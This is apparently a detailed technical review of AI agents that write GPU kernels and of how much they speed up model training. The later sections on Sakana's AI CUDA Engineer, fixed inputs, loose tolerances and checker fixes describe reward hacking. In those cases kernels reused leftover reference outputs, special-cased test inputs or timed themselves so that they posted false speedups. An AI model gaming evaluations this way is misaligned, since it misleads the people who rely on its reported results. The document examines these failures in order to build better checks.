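Pelleriti and colleagues studied 121 runs of four open-source agents, with five language models and 16 tasks from mathematics and programming contests. The agents most often changed numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The researchers then tuned only the numbers in intermediate programs from the mathematics runs, using a statistical search with 24 trials per program. For 13 of the 15 programs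 they compared with the full evolutionary run, tuning matched or beat the run's best score.

This doesn't make the evolutionary search pointless, because the tuned programs had already gone through part of it, and the earlier stages may have found the structure that made tuning worthwhile. Pelleriti and colleagues didn't study kernels or AlphaEvolve, but a tiling rule could easily be the kind of program whose performance depends heavily on a few well-chosen numbers. If so, the 1% saving is just as real, but it is weaker evidence that better language models will find more savings like it.

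### What Google left out

Novikov and colleagues print AlphaEvolve's rule for the Borg scheduler in full, and it is only a few lines long. They don't print the tiling rule, so outsiders can't see what changed. They also don't say which version of Gemini trained faster, which TPU generation it used, or how they measured the 1%. Davis found the Google results impressive but wrote that the paper gave too little information to judge them in depth. Davis also asked how much human time and computing power, and how many attempts, went into AlphaEvolve's results in general, including its failures.

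The saving is small in percentage terms, but a rough calculation suggests that it was many times larger than the compute used by the search. Microsoft AI's run used 8,192 chips for about 510 hours, or 4.2 million chip-hours, so a 1% saving on a run of that size would be about 42,000 chip-hours. If the tiling search tested 6,000 candidates, about as many as Klarna's did, and spent six minutes on one chip for each, it would have used 600 chip-hours, plus the compute needed to run Gemini to write the candidates. The search would still have been worthwhile if the true figures were several times higher.

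Novikov and colleagues report no second search on the same kernel. Repeating the search with a newer Gemini, starting from the improved rule, would help show how much improvement is still possible. Another 20% gain would suggest that there was plenty left for better models to find, while a 1% gain would most likely mean that the easy gains in this kernel had already been found. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues called AlphaEvolve's gains for its own infrastructure and models "moderate" and said that such a gain takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

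### Google's later statements

Google has since said much more about AlphaEvolve, but very little about Gemini's training. When Google Cloud opened a private preview to customers in December 2025, it repeated the figures of 23% and 1%. Novikov and colleagues' May 2026 review of AlphaEvolve's first year describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and reports work on chips, caches, databases and compilers. The review gives no new figure for Gemini, and neither does Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's announcement of the general release in July.

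Google's kernel work has moved beyond tiling rules. MaxKernel uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to plan and write a kernel, fix compilation errors, test the result and find out what is slowing it down. It also returns to autotuning, with one component timing different tile sizes for each working kernel. Wang and colleagues calculated that, on 50 JAXBench tasks, the best of several parallel attempts ran on average 1.62 times as fast as XLA's code. They counted any kernel slower than XLA's as equal to it, which is fair if engineers can keep the old code. These results come from a benchmark, not a Gemini training run.

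Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it says some components of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved. In November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had reviewed the tiling work for the 2025 white paper, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports the remark and also links self-improvement to a faster release schedule.

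These statements are in some tension but may not contradict each other. As The News International describes it, Kavukcuoglu's "recursive self-improvement" includes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. This is much looser than Anthropic's definition, which requires full autonomy. AI help with debugging could bring a release forward by weeks even if research still moved at roughly the speed of the people directing it. It could also do so without making the training run cheaper, so Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't show whether Gemini's saving has grown beyond 1%.

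## From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

Amdahl's law relates the 23% speedup of the Gemini kernel to the 1% cut in Gemini's training time.

### Amdahl's law

Take the length of the whole run as 1, and suppose one component takes up a fraction f of it. Speeding up that component by a factor of s shortens its time from f to f/s and leaves the rest of the run, 1 − f, as it was:

new running time = (1 − f) + f/s

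time saved = 1 − new running time = f(1 − 1/s)

If a kernel takes 10% of a run's time, making it twice as fast saves 5% of that time, and making it ten times as fast saves 9%. No speedup of that kernel can save more than 10%. The savings from several components add up if the components run one after another.

Kernel benchmarks measure s but usually leave out f, which varies widely between operations. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated f for 30 operations on Alibaba's inference clusters. One attention operation took 36% of the GPU time and a common normalization step took 2.5%. Doubling the speed of the attention kernel would save 18% of the GPU time, while doing the same for the normalization kernel would save just over 1%.

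### The Gemini kernel's share

Google hasn't published f for the Gemini kernel, but the formula gives an estimate. With a speedup of 1.23× and a saving of 1%,

f = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 5.3%

If "23%" means the kernel took 23% less time, f is 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or about 4.3%. Either way, eliminating the kernel's running time would shorten Gemini's training by only about 5%. The table uses 5.3%.

| Speedup over the experts' version | Training time saved |
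|---|---|
| 1.23× | 1.0% |
| 1.5× | 1.8% |
| 2× | 2.7% |
| 10× | 4.8% |
| Kernel takes no time | 5.3% |

Each further speedup of the same kernel also saves less, because the kernel has less running time left to cut. A second 1.23× speedup would save about 0.8% of the original training time, and a third about 0.7%.

The 5% is a rough estimate. If Google rounded the saving to 1% from anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share of the run, f, could be anywhere from 2.7% to 8%. The 23% is also an average over input shapes, and the shapes that sped up most may not be the ones that take the most time. Suppose some shapes ran 1.1 times as fast as before and the others 1.36 times as fast. If the shapes with the smaller speedup took up 90% of the kernel's time, f would be about 9%. If they took up only 10% of it, f would be about 4%.

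The average speedup of individual kernels can understate how much they speed up a whole program. In *KernelShift* (2026), Claude Code wrote 18 kernels for running two small language models on a CPU. Timed alone, they averaged 1.5 times the speed of the existing kernels, yet one of the models processed its prompts up to 1.57 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole program couldn't speed up by more than 1.5 times if every kernel were 1.5 times as fast. Either the kernels that take the most running time gained more than the average, or the kernels gained more inside the model than they did alone.

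### Which kernels are left to improve

Speeding up a kernel that takes 5% of training time can save at most 5% of that time, so an agent has to improve many kernels to achieve larger savings. The total savings possible depend on whether matrix multiplication can still be made faster.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, profiled a training step of a 14-billion-parameter language model on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. They classified 64.4% of the time as already optimal, which for such models is mostly time spent in NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library and the widely used attention kernel FlashAttention. The optimizer took another 18.2%. It has to move about 88 GB through memory at every step, which took 56 milliseconds compared with an expected 59 at the speed the chip can sustain, so no kernel doing the same work could be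 much faster. That left 16.1% of the step for AI-written kernels to improve.

In the same study, GPT-5.6 wrote kernels that were correct and faster than the existing ones for 22 of 56 benchmark problems, with a median speedup of 1.235×. Applied to the 16.1%, that success rate and speedup would save about 1.2% of the training step. Agarwal and colleagues project a saving of 2.4%, which matches the higher success rate and speedup they measured on kernels for recommender systems. They didn't train a model with the new kernels, so both savings are projections.

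The label "already optimal" is open to doubt. The Gemini kernel also does matrix multiplication, and Google's experts had already tuned it, yet AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster. A 1.23× speedup across the 64.4% would save 12% of the step. NVIDIA's libraries may well have less room for improvement than one in-house kernel did, but for large models most of the possible savings are in matrix multiplication. When Agarwal and colleagues profiled inference, the share open to AI-written kernels fell from 16.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 8.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model, because matrix multiplication took up more of the time.

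### Kernels that fail inside the model

Amdahl's law assumes that a kernel works as well inside a model as it did alone. *FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for inference. Its benchmark has 384 tasks from 47 model architectures, including language, image and robotics models. The tasks cover single operations, fused operations, whole layers and complete models. The benchmark compares each new kernel with the one that production software already uses, which is a much tougher baseline than plain PyTorch.

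Five agents worked on the operations of 11 of these models for a total of 6,900 agent-hours. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, KDA and AKO guide Claude through a more structured workflow, and Dr. Kernel is a small model trained to write kernels. When the kernels were tested in isolation, Dr. Kernel's were slower on average than the production kernels. The other four agents' kernels ran on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as production, depending on the agent and task size.

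Oliaro and colleagues then put the winning kernels into the models. Each agent had two sets of winners, which made 110 combinations of set and model. Only 22 (20%) ran correctly without changes. The researchers removed the kernels that caused the failures and timed the models that then worked. On average, the best set made them 1.25 times as fast, and the worst slowed them slightly, to 0.96 times their original speed.

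The 1.25× figure combines throughput with latency, the time a user waits for a result. Throughput matters more for training, and the best average improvement in throughput was 1.13×. Language models stayed within 6% of their production speed. The largest gains came in models where the rewritten kernels took up most of the running time, such as an object detector that ran up to 2.2 times as fast.

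Oliaro and colleagues identified a cause for 245 of the removals. In 127 cases the kernel crashed on inputs that the isolated tests had never produced. In 84 it conflicted with the compiler, for instance by calling C++ code that the compiler couldn't trace or by assuming a fixed batch size. Another 27 kernels ran but gave wrong outputs, and the rest hung or failed to load. Kernels also interfered with each other. Of 71 layer kernels that had beaten production when run alone, 26 gave wrong results once the same agent's smaller kernels were running inside them.

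The kernels that were fastest individually didn't always make the best set. Claude Code's layer kernels averaged 4.7 times production speed, compared with 3.1 times for KDA's. But after the removals, all 11 models worked with KDA's kernels and only six with Claude Code's. Both agents use the same Claude model, but KDA adds a planning stage and has a GPT model review the work. A newer model that writes faster kernels may therefore add little to a real system unless the model or its workflow also gets better at making kernels work within that system.

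Even a correct kernel can lose its advantage inside a model. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-optimized layer of an image model that was much faster when tested alone but made the whole model slower. The isolated test loaded the layer's inputs from the chip's main memory. In the model, those inputs were still in fast memory because the previous layer had just produced them, so the new kernel's better way of loading them no longer helped.

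### What changes in training

None of these tests included a backward pass, which accounts for about two thirds of the arithmetic in training. A kernel that makes all the forward arithmetic 1.5 times as fast would save at most about 11% of a training step if the backward pass stayed the same. Speeding up the backward pass requires separate kernels, which people who only run models never use.

*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) shows how much such a kernel can matter. The fast version of a backward kernel was faulty, so training had been using a slow generic one, and the backward pass took 3.4 to 4.4 times as long as the forward pass. Repairing the fast version made the backward pass 1.65 to 2.13 times as fast and the whole training step 1.45 to 1.68 times as fast. If the lower ratio goes with the smaller backward speedup and the higher ratio with the larger one, Amdahl's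 law predicts that the step would run 1.44 to 1.76 times as fast, close to the measured range.

The formula works well here partly because a phone doesn't have to wait for data from other chips. In a large run, chips exchange data while they compute. Suppose a step has five seconds of computation and four seconds of communication, and the two overlap completely, so the step takes five seconds. If faster kernels cut the computation to three seconds, the communication still takes four, so the step becomes only one second shorter.

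*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a communication delay became visible only after other parts of training got faster. The paper's agent speeds up training at Amazon by changing settings, such as how a model is divided among GPUs, without rewriting any kernels. While tuning the open model GLM-4.5 on 128 GPUs, it moved the traffic between experts from the network that connects the servers to the links inside each server, but this made no measurable difference. The agent then made the rest of the step faster. When it later tried a layout that put the traffic back on the network, the step ran about 38% slower. The agent concluded that the slow original step had hidden the time this traffic took. Overlap can therefore hide the benefit of a change until something else improves, so testing changes one at a time can understate their benefits as well as overstate them.

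A new kernel can also undo one of the compiler's optimizations. If an engineer replaces one of two fused operations with a custom kernel, the compiler usually can't analyze the kernel's code and has to run the other operation separately, which sends the matrix to the chip's main memory and back an extra time. The new kernel may be faster than the old operation when tested alone and still make the pair slower.

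Input shapes cause more trouble in mixture-of-experts models, because the number of tokens each expert receives depends on the text. A kernel that is fast when tokens are divided evenly may be slow when one expert gets most of them. *PithTrain* (2026), a training system for such models, therefore leaves the expert layers out of PyTorch's compiler. Designing kernels for irregular shapes can also bring large gains. PyTorch's *Generalized Dot Product Attention* describes an attention kernel for the uneven inputs of recommender models. In some production settings, it was up to 3.5 times as fast as a leading attention kernel in the forward pass, but only up to 1.6 times as fast in the backward pass. Customized kernels across the whole model raised training throughput by more than 30%.

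### Failures during a run

A faster kernel can lengthen a training run if it makes the run less reliable. Microsoft AI's run lost 51 of its roughly 510 hours to restarts and other delays. A kernel that shortened the other 459 hours by 1% would save 4.6 hours. If the same kernel caused occasional crashes that raised the lost time by a tenth, it would add 5.1 hours, and the run would finish about half an hour later.

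Some faults are harder to notice than a crash because the run continues, but they change what the model learns, so a faster run produces a worse model. Fan and colleagues found a setting that appeared to affect only communication but also made the GPUs add up gradients less precisely. Their safeguards include a list of forbidden changes and a check that compares the loss at the first training step with that of the original setup. In tests with deliberate faults, the safeguards caught every bad setting but missed nine errors in the code. One of these errors skipped the step where GPUs combine their gradients, which doesn't affect the loss until after the first update.

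### Agent-written kernels in actual training

Meta has measured how agent-written kernels affect training. KernelEvolve raised an ads model's training throughput by more than 25% on the company's own MTIA chips, so the same work took at least 20% less time. The operations that KernelEvolve sped up must have taken at least a fifth of the original training time, because speeding up an operation can't save more time than it originally took. If their kernels became three times as fast, those operations took at least 30% of the original time.

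This gain is much larger than Gemini's 1%, but KernelEvolve optimized several kinds of operation, while AlphaEvolve's rule affected one kernel. The starting point may also have been weaker. Meta says that on its hardware, operations without their own kernels either run on ordinary processors or use unoptimized code. It doesn't say how much of the ads model ran that way before, or how long the measured training lasted.

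*PithTrain* also used agents to write kernels, and compared whole training steps with those of two established systems, Megatron-LM and TorchTitan. PithTrain was the fastest in four of five setups. On the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS, it processed 312,000 tokens per second, against 238,000 for TorchTitan and 209,000 for Megatron-LM. PithTrain also overlaps computation with communication in a different way and makes heavy use of the compiler, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the kernels. Timing PithTrain with its agent-written kernels and again with standard ones would isolate their contribution.

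Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports a larger improvement that is also hard to attribute. The company doubled the training efficiency of its main ads model, to 20 to 25% utilization, by jointly redesigning kernels, number formats, networking, memory use and the division of work among chips.

Agents can also search for faster training steps directly, which avoids having to guess how much of a kernel's speedup will carry over to the full step. Amazon's agent did this by timing short training runs after each change of settings. On nine production jobs that adapt three pretrained models, it raised throughput per GPU by 1.7× on average over setups the company's experts had tuned. The gains were 7 to 26% on four of NVIDIA's public benchmark setups, but the agent found nothing better on another public setup, for Mixtral-8x22B.

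Fan and colleagues checked that the new production setups matched the old ones' loss over 100 training steps, and they trained one setup for 1,000 steps. Microsoft AI's run had about 224,000 steps. Those checks could easily miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 steps, which would interrupt a run of that length about 20 times.

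## Agents that write kernels, and speedups that are not real

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule couldn't change the Gemini kernel's answers, but an agent that writes a whole kernel can introduce errors. It decides what the chip loads, how the chip rounds and where the result is stored, and a mistake in any of these can produce plausible but wrong numbers. The agent therefore needs a correctness test as well as a timer, and an incorrect kernel that passes an incomplete test can look like a large speedup.

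### How an agent writes a kernel

Google's MaxKernel follows the usual steps. Before the search begins, one component writes tests based on a reference program. The system then freezes the tests, so that the components writing kernels can't change what they have to pass. Each round of the search goes like this:

1. Gemini plans an optimization and writes a kernel.
2. The system compiles the kernel. If that fails, Gemini reads the error message and tries to fix the code.
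3. The system runs the kernel on test inputs and compares its outputs with those of the reference program.
4. If the outputs match, the system times the kernel with different tile sizes and keeps the fastest setting.
5. A profiler records what the chip was doing, which can show, for example, that the arithmetic units were waiting for data. Gemini uses this record to plan the next round.

At the end, the system returns to the fastest correct version it has found.

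The feedback makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 100 separate kernels for each of 50 TPU tasks without any feedback, and none of the kernels compiled for 40 of the tasks. With five rounds of feedback, a typical run produced correct kernels for 48 of the 50 tasks.

### KernelBench and the Stanford kernels

Much of the research on these agents uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, drew up at Stanford and Princeton. Each task supplies a piece of PyTorch code and asks for a faster replacement. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel might fuse, and Level 3 has 50 whole models. The evaluator compares the outputs on five random inputs and times both programs. The benchmark's score is

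fast_p = tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch ÷ all tasks

If a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks, and 20 of them beat PyTorch, its fast_0 is 60% and its fast_1 is 20%. Because fast_1 counts kernels instead of averaging their speedups, a few extremely fast ones can't raise it much. But it still depends on how good the correctness test is and how fast PyTorch was in the comparison.

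In early 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 tasks, 36% of Level 2 and 12% of Level 3 with one attempt per task. When the models could see error messages and profiler results and try again, these figures rose to 43%, 72% and 18%. Since then, PyTorch's KernelAgent and Meta's KernelEvolve have both produced kernels that pass the benchmark's correctness test on all 250 tasks.

An early sign of this progress was *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, May 2025), which described kernels that were a by-product of generating training examples for a kernel-writing model. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed optimizations in ordinary language, then wrote several kernels for each idea. The fastest kernels became starting points for the next round. On an NVIDIA L40S GPU, the best kernel for layer normalization, which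 rescales a layer's values, ran 4.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. A kernel for convolution, an operation common in image models, ran 1.8 times as fast, while one for matrix multiplication was only 1% faster.

In the published history of one convolution kernel, the first version took 7.02 milliseconds, about five times as long as PyTorch's 1.41. In round 2 of the search, the model turned the convolution into a matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers, which halved the time. In round 4, the researchers wrote the idea themselves and supplied a matrix multiplication kernel from an earlier search. By round 6, the kernel took 1.37 milliseconds.

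The comparison favored the new kernels in two ways, which the researchers disclosed. PyTorch computed in 32-bit numbers, while the new kernels could use 16-bit ones as long as their outputs stayed within a tolerance of 0.01. Each new kernel also needed to handle only one input size. An engineer who could accept lower precision could also have sped up PyTorch by changing a setting, so the results don't show that PyTorch users were missing a 1.8× speedup.

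### Three systems from 2026

By 2026 Amazon, Google and Meta had all published systems that write whole kernels, but only Meta reports using its kernels in production.

| System | Training or inference | Baseline | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompoundingKernel (Amazon) | Benchmark problems from both | Optimized PyTorch code from NVIDIA | No |
| MaxKernel (Google) | Mostly forward passes, with one test that included a backward pass | Mainly XLA's compiled code | None reported |
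| KernelEvolve (Meta) | Both, for ads and other recommendation models | Inference: a model already using a compiler and vendor libraries. Training: not stated | Yes |

**CompoundingKernel.** Amazon's agents wrote kernels for SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 models. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correct kernel for every problem. On the 209 problems with public leaderboards, the kernels ran on average 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline. The average is a geometric mean, so a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast cancel out.

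SOL stands for "speed of light", the shortest time the chip could possibly take. The benchmark combines that limit with the times of the baseline and the new kernel:

score = (baseline − limit) ÷ [(kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit)]

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is 1 millisecond and the new kernel takes 4 milliseconds, the score is 9 ÷ (3 + 9) = 0.75. CompoundingKernel averaged 0.82 on single and fused operations, and 0.91 on problems with very low-precision numbers. On single and fused operations, Amazon's kernels were about four times as fast as the baseline, while a perfect kernel would be about ten times as fast.

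Over a thousand agent sessions ran at once, but the number of agents apparently didn't limit the search. A GPU can time only one kernel at once, because a second program would disturb the measurement. Early in the run, every GPU was reserved and about five requests were waiting for each, yet the GPUs were only 13% busy. Each reservation also covered compiling the code, which happens on a CPU. With human approval, the agents that maintained the system moved compilation out of the reserved time and made several other changes. The number of kernels evaluated per hour then rose by a factor of 3.6 on the same GPUs.

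A separate experiment also suggests that measurement was the bottleneck. Amazon compared using a language model to choose which kernel to work on next with using a fixed formula. After 24 hours, the language model's search was ahead on 35 of 38 problems. But it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, and when Qu and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts, it was ahead on only 15. They haven't yet varied the number of agents, which would test the bottleneck directly. If they are right that measurement is the bottleneck, a better language model would speed up such a search less than one might expect, unless it also needed fewer attempts or made them easier to test.

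Returns also fell quickly. The first 2% of candidates brought 81% of the total improvement in the score, although the score flattens near the limit and so understates later gains. The best kernels often came from changes that first made the code slower. On one problem, the search had reached 9.71 times the baseline's speed when an agent rewrote the attention code and the speed dropped to 1.52 times. A search that kept only its fastest kernel would have discarded the rewrite, but two attempts later a kernel with the new attention code reached 13.97 times the baseline's speed, and its descendants reached 27.36 times.

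The system's language model, Claude Opus 5.5, stayed the same throughout, although Amazon calls the system "self-improving". The search improved by building on a growing archive of kernels, and engineers approved changes to the software around it. Qu and colleagues plan to test the kernels in software that serves models to users, where they expect smaller gains because such software already uses tuned kernels.

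**MaxKernel.** Eight of the tasks in Google's benchmark come with a kernel written by human experts. In the introduction to Wang and colleagues' paper, MaxKernel averages 2.32 times XLA's speed on these eight tasks, and the experts' kernels average 2.02. The detailed results give 2.69 and 2.43, which match the averages of the individual speedups listed there. By either set of figures, MaxKernel was between 10 and 15% faster than the experts' kernels on average.

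The results behind that average vary widely by task. On paged attention, which reads stored text from scattered blocks of memory, MaxKernel reached 6.74 times XLA's speed and the experts reached 2.41 times. On a variant for requests of uneven length, MaxKernel reached 1.42 times and the experts 4.65. MaxKernel's figures are the best of five searches. Over all 50 tasks, the best of five averaged 1.62 times XLA's speed, while the median single search averaged 1.39.

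On plain matrix multiplication, both MaxKernel and the experts were only 3% faster than XLA. The Stanford kernels also gained least on matrix multiplication, and Amazon lists it among the operations that ended furthest from the hardware's limit. Since matrix multiplication takes up most of a large model's training time, average speedups over a varied set of kernels are a poor guide to how much time a training run would save.

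Google's one training test was on Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to ordinary attention used in the open model Qwen3-Next. New kernels cut the combined forward and backward pass from 84.5 milliseconds to 18.0 (a 4.70× speedup). The forward pass alone went from 17.1 milliseconds to 10.5, so the backward pass must have become about nine times as fast. The baseline was ordinary JAX code without a custom kernel. But compared with a human-written kernel for a form of attention called MLA, MaxKernel's version cut the running time by 9%.

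Google has released MaxKernel's code. Gemini writes the kernels, and Google trains Gemini on TPUs, so a speedup from using a MaxKernel kernel in a Gemini training run would be a self-applied gain. Wang and colleagues don't report one.

Meta runs KernelEvolve continuously to write kernels for hundreds of models. The company reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times over PyTorch for individual operations. The largest was for the backward pass of a normalization step on its MTIA chip.

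Much of KernelEvolve's value may come from writing kernels that didn't exist before. Meta's ads models use more than 200 operations to prepare their data, and one missing kernel can keep a model from running entirely on a new chip. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write a kernel for one type of chip, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months. Public language models weren't trained on MTIA's manuals, so KernelEvolve looks up the relevant pages and adds them to the prompt.

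The ads models can't write kernels, but KernelEvolve can improve in other ways. It saves successful methods for later searches, and Meta uses records of past searches to train smaller kernel-writing models, with the measured speed of each kernel as the reward. Meta calls this a "compounding flywheel", though its announcement gives no figures for the smaller models' improvement. Because these models train on AI output, the process would continue even if none of the kernels made training cheaper.

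### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that translated PyTorch code into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, and then evolved faster versions. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times and published an archive of about 30,000 kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the correctness test.

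Qu and colleagues attribute the false result to memory left over from the reference program. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, lists the same trick among common ways to cheat. The evaluator runs the reference program first, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel then reserves space for its output, gets the same piece of memory and computes nothing. The evaluator finds the correct answer there and records a very short running time.

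Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work. The language model can do this by accident. If one candidate doesn't write its output but gets an excellent score, an evolutionary search will choose it as a parent and its descendants will inherit the flaw, so more searching makes the problem worse.

Sakana apologized and confirmed that its system had exploited the evaluator. It said the system had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and promised to revise the paper. The company's statement appears in an updated news story, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

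In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in which they ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× once they excluded tasks with known flaws. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's test had false speedups of 50× to 120×.

Lange and colleagues then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and starting values, measures time in several ways and covers backward passes. On its tasks, their agent's forward kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and its backward kernels had smaller speedups. They also used language models to check each kernel for errors before the GPU tests. The models were correct for 82% of kernels on compilation errors, 80% on memory errors and 73% on numerical errors. These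 checks can help decide which kernels to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

In 2026, Hari and colleagues still had to screen Sakana's original archive when they compared their own kernels with it on 59 problems. For each problem, they reviewed the code of the fastest Sakana kernel marked correct. If it cheated or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

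### Fixed inputs

A kernel can pass a test by working only on the inputs in that test. KernelBench draws its test inputs uniformly from between 0 and 1, so none are negative. One task is to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged. The output was correct for every number in the test, and the measured speedup was 374×.

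*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) catches such kernels by repeating the test with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the ReLU kernel. The other two multipliers can reveal different faults, such as values that grow too large for the number format.

It is harder to judge whether a kernel should have to handle input sizes outside the benchmark. A kernel written for one matrix shape can be legitimate if the model only ever uses that shape, so Zhang and colleagues keep the shapes fixed. Amazon's stricter checks include shapes the benchmark never uses. Kernels in real models can need to handle such shapes, as Oliaro and colleagues found when many kernels that had passed isolated tests crashed inside working models.

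### Weak baselines

A speedup can also be inflated even when the kernel's outputs are all correct. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can multiply 32-bit matrices in a format called TF32, which rounds the inputs slightly and can be up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench leaves it off. A generated kernel that only calls NVIDIA's library with TF32 on will therefore appear much faster than PyTorch.

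In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested seven models without letting them see any test results, and took the best of five attempts at each task. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the usual rules. With TF32 turned on for PyTorch and the extra inputs added, its average fell to 0.88, slower than PyTorch itself. On Level 2, where many tasks involve matrix multiplication, most of the drop came from turning on TF32, which cut the average from 1.67 to 0.88. The extra inputs then lowered it only to 0.85. On Level 1 the extra inputs alone cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17.

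The models in this experiment couldn't revise their kernels. Agents that can test and revise their work do much better, but their speedups also depend on the baseline. On Amazon's own machines, CompoundingKernel's kernels averaged 11.2 times the speed of code from PyTorch's compiler. On the benchmark's timing basis, the same kernels averaged 4.47 times the speed of NVIDIA's baseline. Much of the gap between these figures arises because the compiler's code took about 2.1 times as long to run as NVIDIA's baseline. The faster clock on Amazon's machines accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.2.

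The most useful baseline for a company is the kernel it already runs. Yang and colleagues tested six coding agents on operations from Alibaba's inference clusters, and none matched the production kernels overall. The best agent reached about 11% of the hardware's limit, with each operation weighted by how much GPU time it uses. The researchers' own specialized agent beat the production kernels on two attention operations. Many of the six coding agents' passing solutions relied on existing PyTorch operations. Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the tests, but only 43.8% of its solutions used the kernel language that the task required.

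### Loose tolerances

An evaluator has to allow for small rounding differences between kernels. The usual test accepts an output if

|kernel's output − reference output| ≤ a + r × |reference output|

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. Suppose both are 0.1, as MaxKernel sets them for two kinds of layer that are common in language models. A kernel that returned nothing but zeros would then pass whenever every correct output was smaller than about 0.11. Wang and colleagues report no such case, but several flawed KernelBench tasks had outputs small enough for this kind of error to go unnoticed.

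Amazon's agents had a subtler problem with the backward pass for attention, a training operation. Their fastest kernel at one point ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline by using 16-bit arithmetic, although the task called for 32-bit. It passed all the official tests, but Amazon's extra tests on other input shapes showed that the rounding errors grew as the sums got longer. More precise arithmetic lowered the speedup to 4.17×. The search continued from the corrected kernel and eventually reached 15.20×.

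### Checking the checkers

A kernel must pass many checks before Amazon submits it to the benchmark, including tests on unfamiliar shapes, extreme values and 16 sets of random inputs, and a search for memory errors. Another program audits the agents' shell commands every day. Running every check on every candidate would have taken too much GPU time, so only 2.6% of candidates got the extra correctness tests during the search. These included 95% of the kernels that set a speed record in their search, which are the most likely to be used. Of the record-setters tested, 96% passed.

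Amazon had to fix its checks during the run. For a while, its scorer accepted kernels that had completed only some of the tests. Some kernels also timed several versions of themselves on first use and ran the fastest, which Amazon later banned as a reward hack. Removing this step from one kernel reduced its speed by 6%. When NVIDIA ran its own agents on the benchmark, it rejected 14.5% of their submissions for cheating.

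A mathematical proof that a kernel is correct would avoid many of these issues. Qu and colleagues looked for tools to do this, but none could model some of the newest instructions on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and the best tool covered only about 16% of the problems. So they tested their kernels but did not prove them correct.

### What people still supply

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares kernels that AI agents wrote with and without human help. The Baidu team had entered a contest to speed up five inference operations on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. In the assisted version, Codex and Claude Code wrote the kernels, while people built the testing system, chose example code and decided which kernels to keep. When progress stalled, they switched between GPT and Claude models or suggested another programming language. In the automatic version,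 a system called LoongFlow searched for kernels on its own. The table gives speeds relative to kernels from FlashInfer, an open library for running language models.

| Operation | With human help | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68× | 14.54× |
| Choosing which tokens to attend to | 18.05× | 3.81× |
| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 13.70× | 1.03× |
| Expert layers | 1.62× | 0.27× |
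| Gated DeltaNet, writing a reply | 1.12× | 0.83× |

The assisted kernels were faster every time, and two of the automatic ones were slower than the library. But the two versions used different agent software, so human help may not explain the whole gap. The assisted runs also relied mainly on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *D2K-Bench* that newer models still benefit from expert advice. They gave agents 26 tasks with and without an explanation of how an expert would design the kernel, but never showed them the expert's code. The advice raised the average speedup for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 1.69× to 2.49×.

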